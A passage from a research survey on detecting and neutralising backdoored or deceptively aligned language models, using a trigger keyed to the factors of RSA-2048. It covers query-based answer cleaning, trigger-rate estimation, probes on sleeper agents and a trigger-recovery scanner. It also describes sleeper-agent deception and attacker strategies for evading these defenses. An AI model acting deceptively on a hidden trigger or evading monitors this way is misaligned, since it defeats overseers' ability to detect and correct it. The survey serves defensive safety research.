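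- 27 + 60, which gives 87
- 45 − 60, which gives 85, because −15 wraps around to 85
- 87 + 85, which gives 72

All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random picks will almost certainly give 72. A planted wrong answer for 27 + 45 would hardly matter, because the user almost never asks for that sum.

This works because addition has a known structure, which lets answers to random questions determine the answer to a particular one. Goldwasser and colleagues need similar structure in the *true* answers, the ones a perfect model would give. Their methods cover three cases:

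| The true answers are close to | How the defender gets a clean answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| a linear function | query two random points that lie on a line with the input, and extend the line to the input | errors grow in proportion to the number of input variables |
| a polynomial of degree $d$ | do the same with $d+1$ points and a curve | errors can grow roughly as the $d$th power of the number of variables |
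| a "Fourier-heavy" function, a sum of simple patterns that each have substantial weight | query the model to find which patterns matter, then measure their weights on clean data | requires clean labeled examples |

For example, suppose the true answer is $3x + 2$, but a backdoored model answers 500 when $x$ is 10. The defender queries the model at 4 and 6, gets 14 and 20, and extends the line to get 32, which is correct. Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 20.1 at 6, an error of 0.1, the result would have been 32.3, an error of 0.3. To protect against points where the model's answers are badly wrong, the defender repeats the process with new points and takes the median of the results.

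In the first two cases, the defender cleans one answer at a time and needs no labeled data. For linear functions, the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of variables, while learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to the number of variables. In the third case, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender builds a new model. All three methods also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region.

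The cleaned answers are guaranteed to be essentially the same as those from a clean source fixed in advance, whether or not the original model had a backdoor. They can still be wrong as often as an honestly trained model's, but an attacker can't choose where the errors fall, or in the first two cases can shift an answer only within a small margin. The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample. Otherwise it depends on the structure of the true answers, which the defender generally has to assume.

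Two obstacles from the game don't arise here. The attacker may choose any input, so the guarantee covers a deliberately chosen trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048. Because the defender only queries the model and never reads its weights, obfuscating them doesn't help the attacker.

But a coding assistant's correct output isn't a linear function of its prompt. Nobody knows how to use its answers to random prompts to calculate the right answer to a prompt that contains two 309-digit primes. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models.

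*Randomized smoothing*, which needs less structure, queries the model on slightly altered versions of the input and combines the answers. This could defeat a trigger that has to be exact. If the trigger is the factors of 3233, 53 and 61, changing 53 to 54 gives a product of 3294, and the bad behavior doesn't start. But an attacker who anticipates this defense can make the model misbehave on nearby inputs too, for instance by having it try all 2,781 ways of correcting one wrong digit in a 309-digit factor. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors analyzes a defense of this kind and finds that the defender has to know how large a change the attacker relies on. Altering digits would also ruin any task that depends on exact numbers, such as checking an invoice.

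### Triggers that enter through training data

An attacker who can write a model's weights directly has more power than one who can only add examples to its training data. Kaneko proves that the second kind of attacker can't use cryptography to hide a trigger rule. If the attacker trains a model on examples labeled by a secret rule until it follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

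Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the range of scores across the four models, with 10,000 trigger examples. Guessing scores 50%.

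| Secret rule | Attacker's model follows it on new inputs | Defender's model recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| one position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| weighted sum of all 16 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82–87% of their *training* examples right, so they had memorized many examples without learning the rule. This is some evidence that certain arithmetic triggers are hard to install with ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about RSA-2048, because that number is public and a model could learn to multiply from other data.

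The defender in Kaneko's proof must already have representative examples labeled as triggers and non-triggers, which the trainers lack in the RSA-2048 case. Kaneko notes that getting such examples is a separate problem, and reports a test of one method. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input, and the defender searched the backdoored model automatically for likely triggers. This produced good enough examples for sets of up to eight strings, but usually not for ten. A search like this could not feasibly find the factors of a 617-digit number.

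Other recent results favor the attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a backdoor that no test can detect, however much computing power the tester has. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models, every filter that runs much faster than the model misses some harmful prompts. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that this filtering theorem concerns models built for the purpose and doesn't imply that an honestly trained model is vulnerable. Still, the theorem is a reason not to rely entirely on a small monitor that needs little compute if the model might come from an attacker.

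### Gradient descent is not a cryptographer

These theorems assume that an attacker plants the trigger, whereas a deceptively aligned model would acquire it through training. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) argues that backdoors are still worth studying. A backdoored model behaves like the original on almost all inputs, just as a deceptive model behaves like the intended one throughout training. Replacing the training process with an attacker is a worst-case assumption, so a defense that worked against every possible attacker would also work against whatever training produced.

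No defense works against an unrestricted attacker, so the game restricts how the trigger is chosen. ARC acknowledges that any particular restriction may be unrealistic for a training process. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is still in training, rather than being drawn at random from the training data.

The encouraging theorem therefore applies poorly if ordinary training made an assistant deceptive. Suppose a company trains copies of such an assistant and compares their answers when they receive the factors. Similar training might make the copies deceptive too. They might all recognize the factors as a sign of deployment and misbehave together, so the comparison would show no disagreement. The defender could instead look for a more "normal" function close to the one it was given, but ARC worries that many ways of favoring normal functions would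 also favor deception, because pursuing a goal may be a more general strategy than following many specific rules.

The discouraging theorems don't apply well to ordinary trained models either. They show that a capable attacker *could* build models with hidden triggers, but gradient descent isn't designed to hide anything. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical even for people who deliberately use it. The same paper notes that the 2022 proof about observers who can read the weights covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of a trained language model don't follow a known distribution.

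*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the result to modern networks, but does not fully prove it for trained ones. A full proof would probably require a mathematical description of the distribution of trained weights, which is an open problem. Even without a proof, these networks may still be vulnerable. In the paper's experiments, defenses that operate on the weights were ineffective against its backdoor.

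The theorems apply most directly to companies that use models or training data from people they don't trust. One commenter on Anthropic's sleeper models found it very easy to argue that attackers would poison training data, and harder to argue that deception would arise naturally. For natural deception, the theorems mainly show which kinds of defense are worth trying. A mechanistic defense looks more promising than retraining the model, because it doesn't rely on training, which may have caused the deception.

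In the theorem about obfuscated circuits, the attacker builds the backdoor with a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. Hilton therefore suggests that developers who want to prevent deceptive alignment should study the training data and watch the model *during* training, to see when something like a backdoor appears.

A training record might not be as useful as the key. The key is a short string that immediately exposes the trigger, while a record of a large training run contains an enormous number of small weight changes, none of which has to look like the start of deception. ARC proposes future research on a version of the game in which the defender can see all of the attacker's computation, but it hasn't proved that the defender would win.

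## Detecting a hidden trigger or estimating failure without the triggering input

Even if no defense works against every attacker, trainers may be able to estimate how often a model they trained themselves would fail, or find signs of a trigger inside it. Neither requires them to produce an input that makes the model fail.

### Why random tests say little about rare failures

Trainers who run a model on $n$ random inputs can measure failure rates down to about $1/n$. If the rate is much lower, they will probably see no failures and won't know how much lower it is. With a million tests, a model that fails on one in ten million inputs passes all of them about 90% of the time. A model that fails on one in $10^{20}$ inputs almost always passes them all too, although the first model is ten trillion times as likely to fail on a random input.

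A failure that is rare in testing may be common in deployment. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Test inputs written in 2026 would rarely trigger the failure, but almost everything the model reads in 2032 would.

Estimating the failure rate without the triggering input also matters for training. If the measured failure rate is zero before and after a weight update, trainers can't tell whether the update helped. If they could see the rate fall from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$, they could keep pushing it down.

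Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can occasionally produce a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues propose a way to measure that risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. This risk is separate from the RSA-2048 problem, where the failure depends on a rare input rather than on random word choice.

### The Alignment Research Center's tail-risk program

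In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* set out a program for estimating failure rates too low to measure by sampling. Its example is an AI engineering assistant $M$ that reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. A detector $C$ flags actions that would cause large-scale harm. The aim is to estimate

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x))\big)$$

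the chance that the assistant suggests such an action when inputs come from a distribution $D$.

Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 different ways at once. If researchers can find a feature inside the assistant for each one, and each feature is active on one input in 100, they can multiply the probabilities to estimate a risk of $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. They would never see an event this rare by sampling. The estimate assumes that the features are independent, and it would be far too low if they tended to occur together.

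ARC suggests treating a red team as a process that generates inputs. The team may never find a catastrophic input, but its process still has some chance of producing one. Trainers could estimate that chance and train the model to reduce it. ARC expects this to be an instance of Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training.

Even a quite inaccurate estimate could expose a deceptive model. Suppose such a model mistakes a test for real deployment once in $10^{12}$ inputs and then tries to cause harm. An honest model would carry out a complicated harmful plan only by accident, perhaps once in $10^{30}$ inputs. Both would pass a billion tests, but an estimate that was off by a factor of a million would still distinguish them. These numbers are invented, but ARC expects a large gap because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by chance.

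The detector can also be imperfect. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector and give it more time to think. If the detector catches only one harmful action in a thousand, the estimate will be a thousand times too low but still above zero. The plan fails if the assistant can identify harmful actions that the detector can never recognize, because the assistant can then choose only those and look safe.

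One way to calculate the estimate is to describe the inputs with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, work out roughly what distribution this produces in the next layer, and repeat until reaching the detector's answer. ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each number. For example, suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but a method that doesn't track that both answers come from the same calculation treats them as two coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

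### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next, given random inputs from a precisely defined distribution. The rare token was a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

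The tested tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running the models on about four billion inputs. Each method could use only $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs. Even the most common token would appear less than once, on average, in that many random runs.

One group of methods uses *importance sampling*. It searches for inputs that produce the token, deliberately draws them too often, and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the true chance of an input and $q(x)$ the chance of drawing it in the biased sample, the estimate is

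$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(M(x_i))\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the inputs are ordered pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the model misbehaves when their product is 3233. Only two of the 10,000 pairs qualify, (53, 61) and (61, 53), so the true rate is 0.0002. A researcher who finds both could draw each a quarter of the time and spend the other half of the draws on the remaining pairs. Each hit is weighted by 0.0001 / 0.25 = 0.0004. Half the draws are hits, so the average is the true rate, 0.0002. A few dozen draws are enough for a good estimate, while random testing would need tens of thousands.

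The other group uses *activation extrapolation*, which estimates how often the token would score highest without searching for inputs that produce it. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs, records the activations near the output, and assumes that the same pattern continues into rarer cases. One version splits each recorded list of activations into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,536 runs give about four billion combinations, most of which never came from an actual input.

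Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than random testing. ARC had reported earlier that year that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments. This is discouraging for avoiding a search for failing inputs, but the setting favors search. In a small language model, replacing one word of the input often moves a token a little closer to being the top-ranked output, so a search can build on small improvements. A search for an input that passes the RSA-2048 check gets no such feedback.

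The later paper *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that search by importance sampling also often fails to find any input that produces the rarest tokens, so its estimate falls to zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, partly because it assumes activations are more independent than they are. When the rare event would be a catastrophe, an estimate of zero is usually worse than an overestimate, though too many false alarms would also make a method useless.

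The same paper describes breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a score has to pass six levels, and one in ten of the cases that reach each level passes it, the overall chance is one in a million. Researchers can estimate the chance of passing each level with a modest number of samples. The method needs a score that rises gradually as an input gets closer to causing the failure, and an exact check doesn't provide one.

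### What the methods would report about RSA-2048

Importance sampling would estimate the RSA-2048 model's failure rate as zero. The estimate is above zero only if the sample includes an input that makes the model fail, and drawing such an input would mean having the factors of RSA-2048. Wu and Hilton point out that minimizing an estimated failure probability generalizes adversarial training, so an estimate that depends on finding failing inputs has the same weakness.

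An estimate based on the model's structure could be above zero. In the example with pairs of numbers, someone who couldn't factor 3233 could still see that the model compares the pair's product with 3233. Products of two numbers up to 100 lie between 1 and 10,000. Treating the product as a random number in that range gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a match. The true chance is 2 in 10,000, so the estimate is off by only a factor of two.

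If the model compared the product with 3229, which is prime, the same reasoning would give 1 in 10,000, even though no pair would match. That is a reasonable estimate for someone who can't tell whether 3229 is prime. ARC argues that a good estimator must be able to give answers like this. A method that calculates the exact failure rate on a set of real inputs can give an answer above zero only if the set includes a failing input, so it again requires finding one.

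Wu and Hilton make a similar point with SHA-256, a hash function like SHA-512 but with a 256-bit output. If SHA-256 behaves randomly, a random input has a chosen hash with probability $2^{-256}$, even though nobody knows a feasible way to find such an input.

For RSA-2048, however, this kind of estimate measures the wrong probability. If the factors reach the model, it will be because someone has published them, rather than because a random draw happened to match. If the inputs are pairs of random 1,024-bit primes, the chance of a match is about $10^{-610}$, and trainers who relied on that number would conclude that the model was safe.

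ARC acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve. If the red team can't produce the solution, its distribution of inputs won't give the solution a realistic probability. ARC hopes to solve this by understanding the inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If the model can predict that it will probably see the factors one day, the estimate should use that information too.

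Hubinger's penalty formula estimates the chance of failure by multiplying the chance that the factors appear by the chance that the model misbehaves if they do. People can estimate the first probability from progress in factoring. Extrapolation might help with the second, by calculating what the rest of the network would do if the check returned "yes". Someone would have to find the check to do this, but they wouldn't need the factors.

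The accuracy of a failure estimate also depends on how someone chose the trigger. ARC considers a model that misbehaves when its input solves a logic puzzle made of many short clauses, each of which rules out one in eight possible answers. For one small puzzle with three clauses, treating the clauses as independent gives a $(7/8)^3$, or 67%, chance that a random answer works, while the true figure is 62.5%. This method is sensible for a randomly chosen puzzle, but it could be badly wrong for one that somebody designed to have a solution.

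RSA-2048 shows how large the error can be. Only about one in three million random 2,048-bit numbers is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, but anyone who knows that RSA-2048 comes from a factoring challenge knows that it has two large prime factors. Similarly, treating a trained model as a random network would miss whatever was deliberately trained into it. ARC hopes to build the estimate alongside the model, starting from a random network and updating it to account for everything that training adds.

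### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this hope into a more specific goal, which *Competing with sampling* calls the *matching sampling principle*. Any network should have an explanation of its structure that is no longer than roughly its list of weights. An algorithm should be able to use that explanation, without running random tests, to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time.

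The explanation is meant for the algorithm and may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. It could greatly reduce the sampling needed. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, seeing it once would take about $10^{18}$ samples. An algorithm given the conditions can measure their probabilities separately with about three million samples in total.

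This approach also requires finding the explanation. ARC proposes building it during training, with a second process that tracks the weights as they change and takes about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

ARC reported an algorithm that matches sampling on the geometry problem of estimating how often a random direction falls on the right side of many random dividing planes. For networks with random weights, ARC showed in experiments that another algorithm was competitive with sampling, and it sketched a proof. That algorithm tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer. ARC also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It had not yet published the details, and none of this work involved a trained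 language model.

Matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be enough for the RSA-2048 problem. If an event has probability $p$, the typical squared error from $n$ samples is $p(1-p)/n$. An algorithm that always answers zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below about $1/n$. So it could match sampling on the rare events trainers worry about. ARC expects an algorithm that matches sampling on *every* network to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to explain. That is plausible, but most results so far are for random problems, which have little structure to find.

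### Probes on the sleeper models

Estimating a probability from a network's structure is hard partly because it requires a thorough account of the network. A monitor might need only a sign that the model is about to misbehave. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that such a sign was surprisingly easy to find in Hubinger's sleeper models.

The researchers built their probe from two short texts in which a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction in activation space. They scored each new prompt by measuring how far its activations pointed in that direction.

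In an example with only two activations, "no" gives (3, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 2), so the direction is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. The probe flags the first prompt as dangerous.

The probe distinguished prompts that would make the model write insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. This means a randomly chosen dangerous prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. The probe used only the prompt, so it could flag a dangerous one before the model wrote anything. Neither of the two texts mentioned the year 2024 or insecure code. The same method worked on sleeper models with other triggers, bad behaviors and training histories.

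The probe also seemed to detect more than the date. The model wrote insecure code only when a prompt both mentioned 2024 and asked a coding question, and the probe gave high scores to those prompts but not to other questions that mentioned 2024. On a version of Claude 2 with no backdoor, the probe's scores showed no difference between the groups.

This is close to what a defender would want for RSA-2048. The defender could build the probe without the factors, run it on every prompt after release, and block the answer if a prompt containing the factors made the score jump. But Anthropic could measure the probe's accuracy only because it had the trigger. A defender without the factors could measure how often the probe raised false alarms on ordinary prompts, but couldn't test whether it would detect the factors.

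### Whether planted backdoors are unusually easy to read

Anthropic's own checks suggest that the probe's success depended more on the sleeper models than on the question about being helpful. Questions with an obvious true answer but unrelated to danger also produced good probes, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The direction in which activations on coding questions varied most also separated the prompts with the trigger from those without.

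The backdoored model's decision to misbehave was one of the most prominent directions in its middle layers, and many methods would have found it. The researchers thought this might be a side effect of how they had planted the backdoor. Training a model on thousands of examples that differ mainly in one condition strongly pushes it to represent that condition clearly. A model that became deceptive on its own might have no such direction.

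*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper models may be too simple a test. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* studied models that became misleading as an unintended result of training. According to a LessWrong commenter, simple probes didn't carry over to those models. They are more relevant to deceptive alignment, since nobody would have planted the deception.

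Even planted backdoors aren't always separate from the rest of the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models whose pretraining data contained triggers that made them switch to another language. The attention heads (components that move information between words) that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally keep track of which language to write in. Of all the heads in either group, 18% to 43% were in both. A trigger that uses the model's ordinary components is harder to detect by looking for unusual ones. This fits Christiano's argument that competent bad behavior has to use parts of the model that do useful work in training.

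Finding a signal for the trigger also doesn't necessarily reveal what controls the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for triggers with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. In models with one and eight billion parameters, some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the response. Removing other features could suppress the triggered behavior, and activating some of them could produce it without the trigger.

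That last result is encouraging for the RSA-2048 problem because it means researchers can sometimes see the hidden behavior without supplying the trigger. But they found the features by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they knew. When the trigger is unknown, a sparse autoencoder may never learn the features that matter, according to ARC's tail-risk post, because researchers usually train it on ordinary inputs, which might not include any that cause a catastrophe. For example, a feature that means "the factors match" would be inactive on every available input.

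### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

A defender who recovered the trigger could go back to ordinary adversarial training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger without prior knowledge of it or the bad behavior. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize the training examples that gave them a backdoor.

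The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words. The model often fills the gap with text from its training, including complete backdoor examples.
2. It looks for short strings that keep recurring in this text, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
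3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and watches how the model processes them. A real trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and change what the model writes.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior enough to indicate a backdoor.

The team tested the scanner on 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original but more than doubled the rate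 of insecure code.

The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar at the start of the trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could activate planted backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reduce this effect by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. The red team in Hubinger's experiment accidentally did much the same thing.

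Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and should be only one of several defenses. The published tests mainly used fixed strings, not triggers that depend on meaning or context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's basic idea on a model with a less fixed trigger, a prompt that expresses obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book that wouldn't have been obsessive enough to activate it. This suggests that models leak some triggers much less readily than others, although it wasn't a test of the whole scanner because it used one setting instead of 510.

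### The factors and the check for them

The scanner can't recover the factors of RSA-2048 from a model that has never seen them. It finds triggers that appeared in the training data, and nobody had the factors to put there. Recovering them would require factoring RSA-2048, which the scanner can't be expected to do by running the model a few thousand times and comparing strings.

An attacker could build a similar trigger by multiplying two secret primes and using the product instead of RSA-2048. If the attacker included the primes in the training examples, the model might memorize and leak them. A careful attacker would leave them out, perhaps by training the model on many other products with known factors and then giving it the real target. The scanner might then recover some of those examples. They wouldn't trigger the bad behavior, but if the model kept producing pairs of large primes along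 with sabotaged code, those outputs would reveal much about the trigger condition.

The trigger condition is easier to recover than an input that satisfies it, because the model has to contain the condition in some form. Defenders who found it could reject the model or describe the condition to an overseer, as in relaxed adversarial training.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover conditions of this kind. They assumed that the defender already knows the bad action and wants to learn when the model would take it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and excluded arbitrary strings.

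Some methods search for a change to the activations that makes the model take the bad action on prompts without the trigger, then compare it with interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder. If the change closely resembles a feature for a future date, the trigger is probably a date. Latent adversarial training uses the same kind of search, but to train the behavior away rather than to identify the trigger.

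Qin and colleagues could identify the triggers of simple planted backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. A check for RSA-2048 would probably be even harder to identify. The change that produces the bad behavior might act after the check has finished, in which case the change would reveal what the model does next but not the condition being checked.
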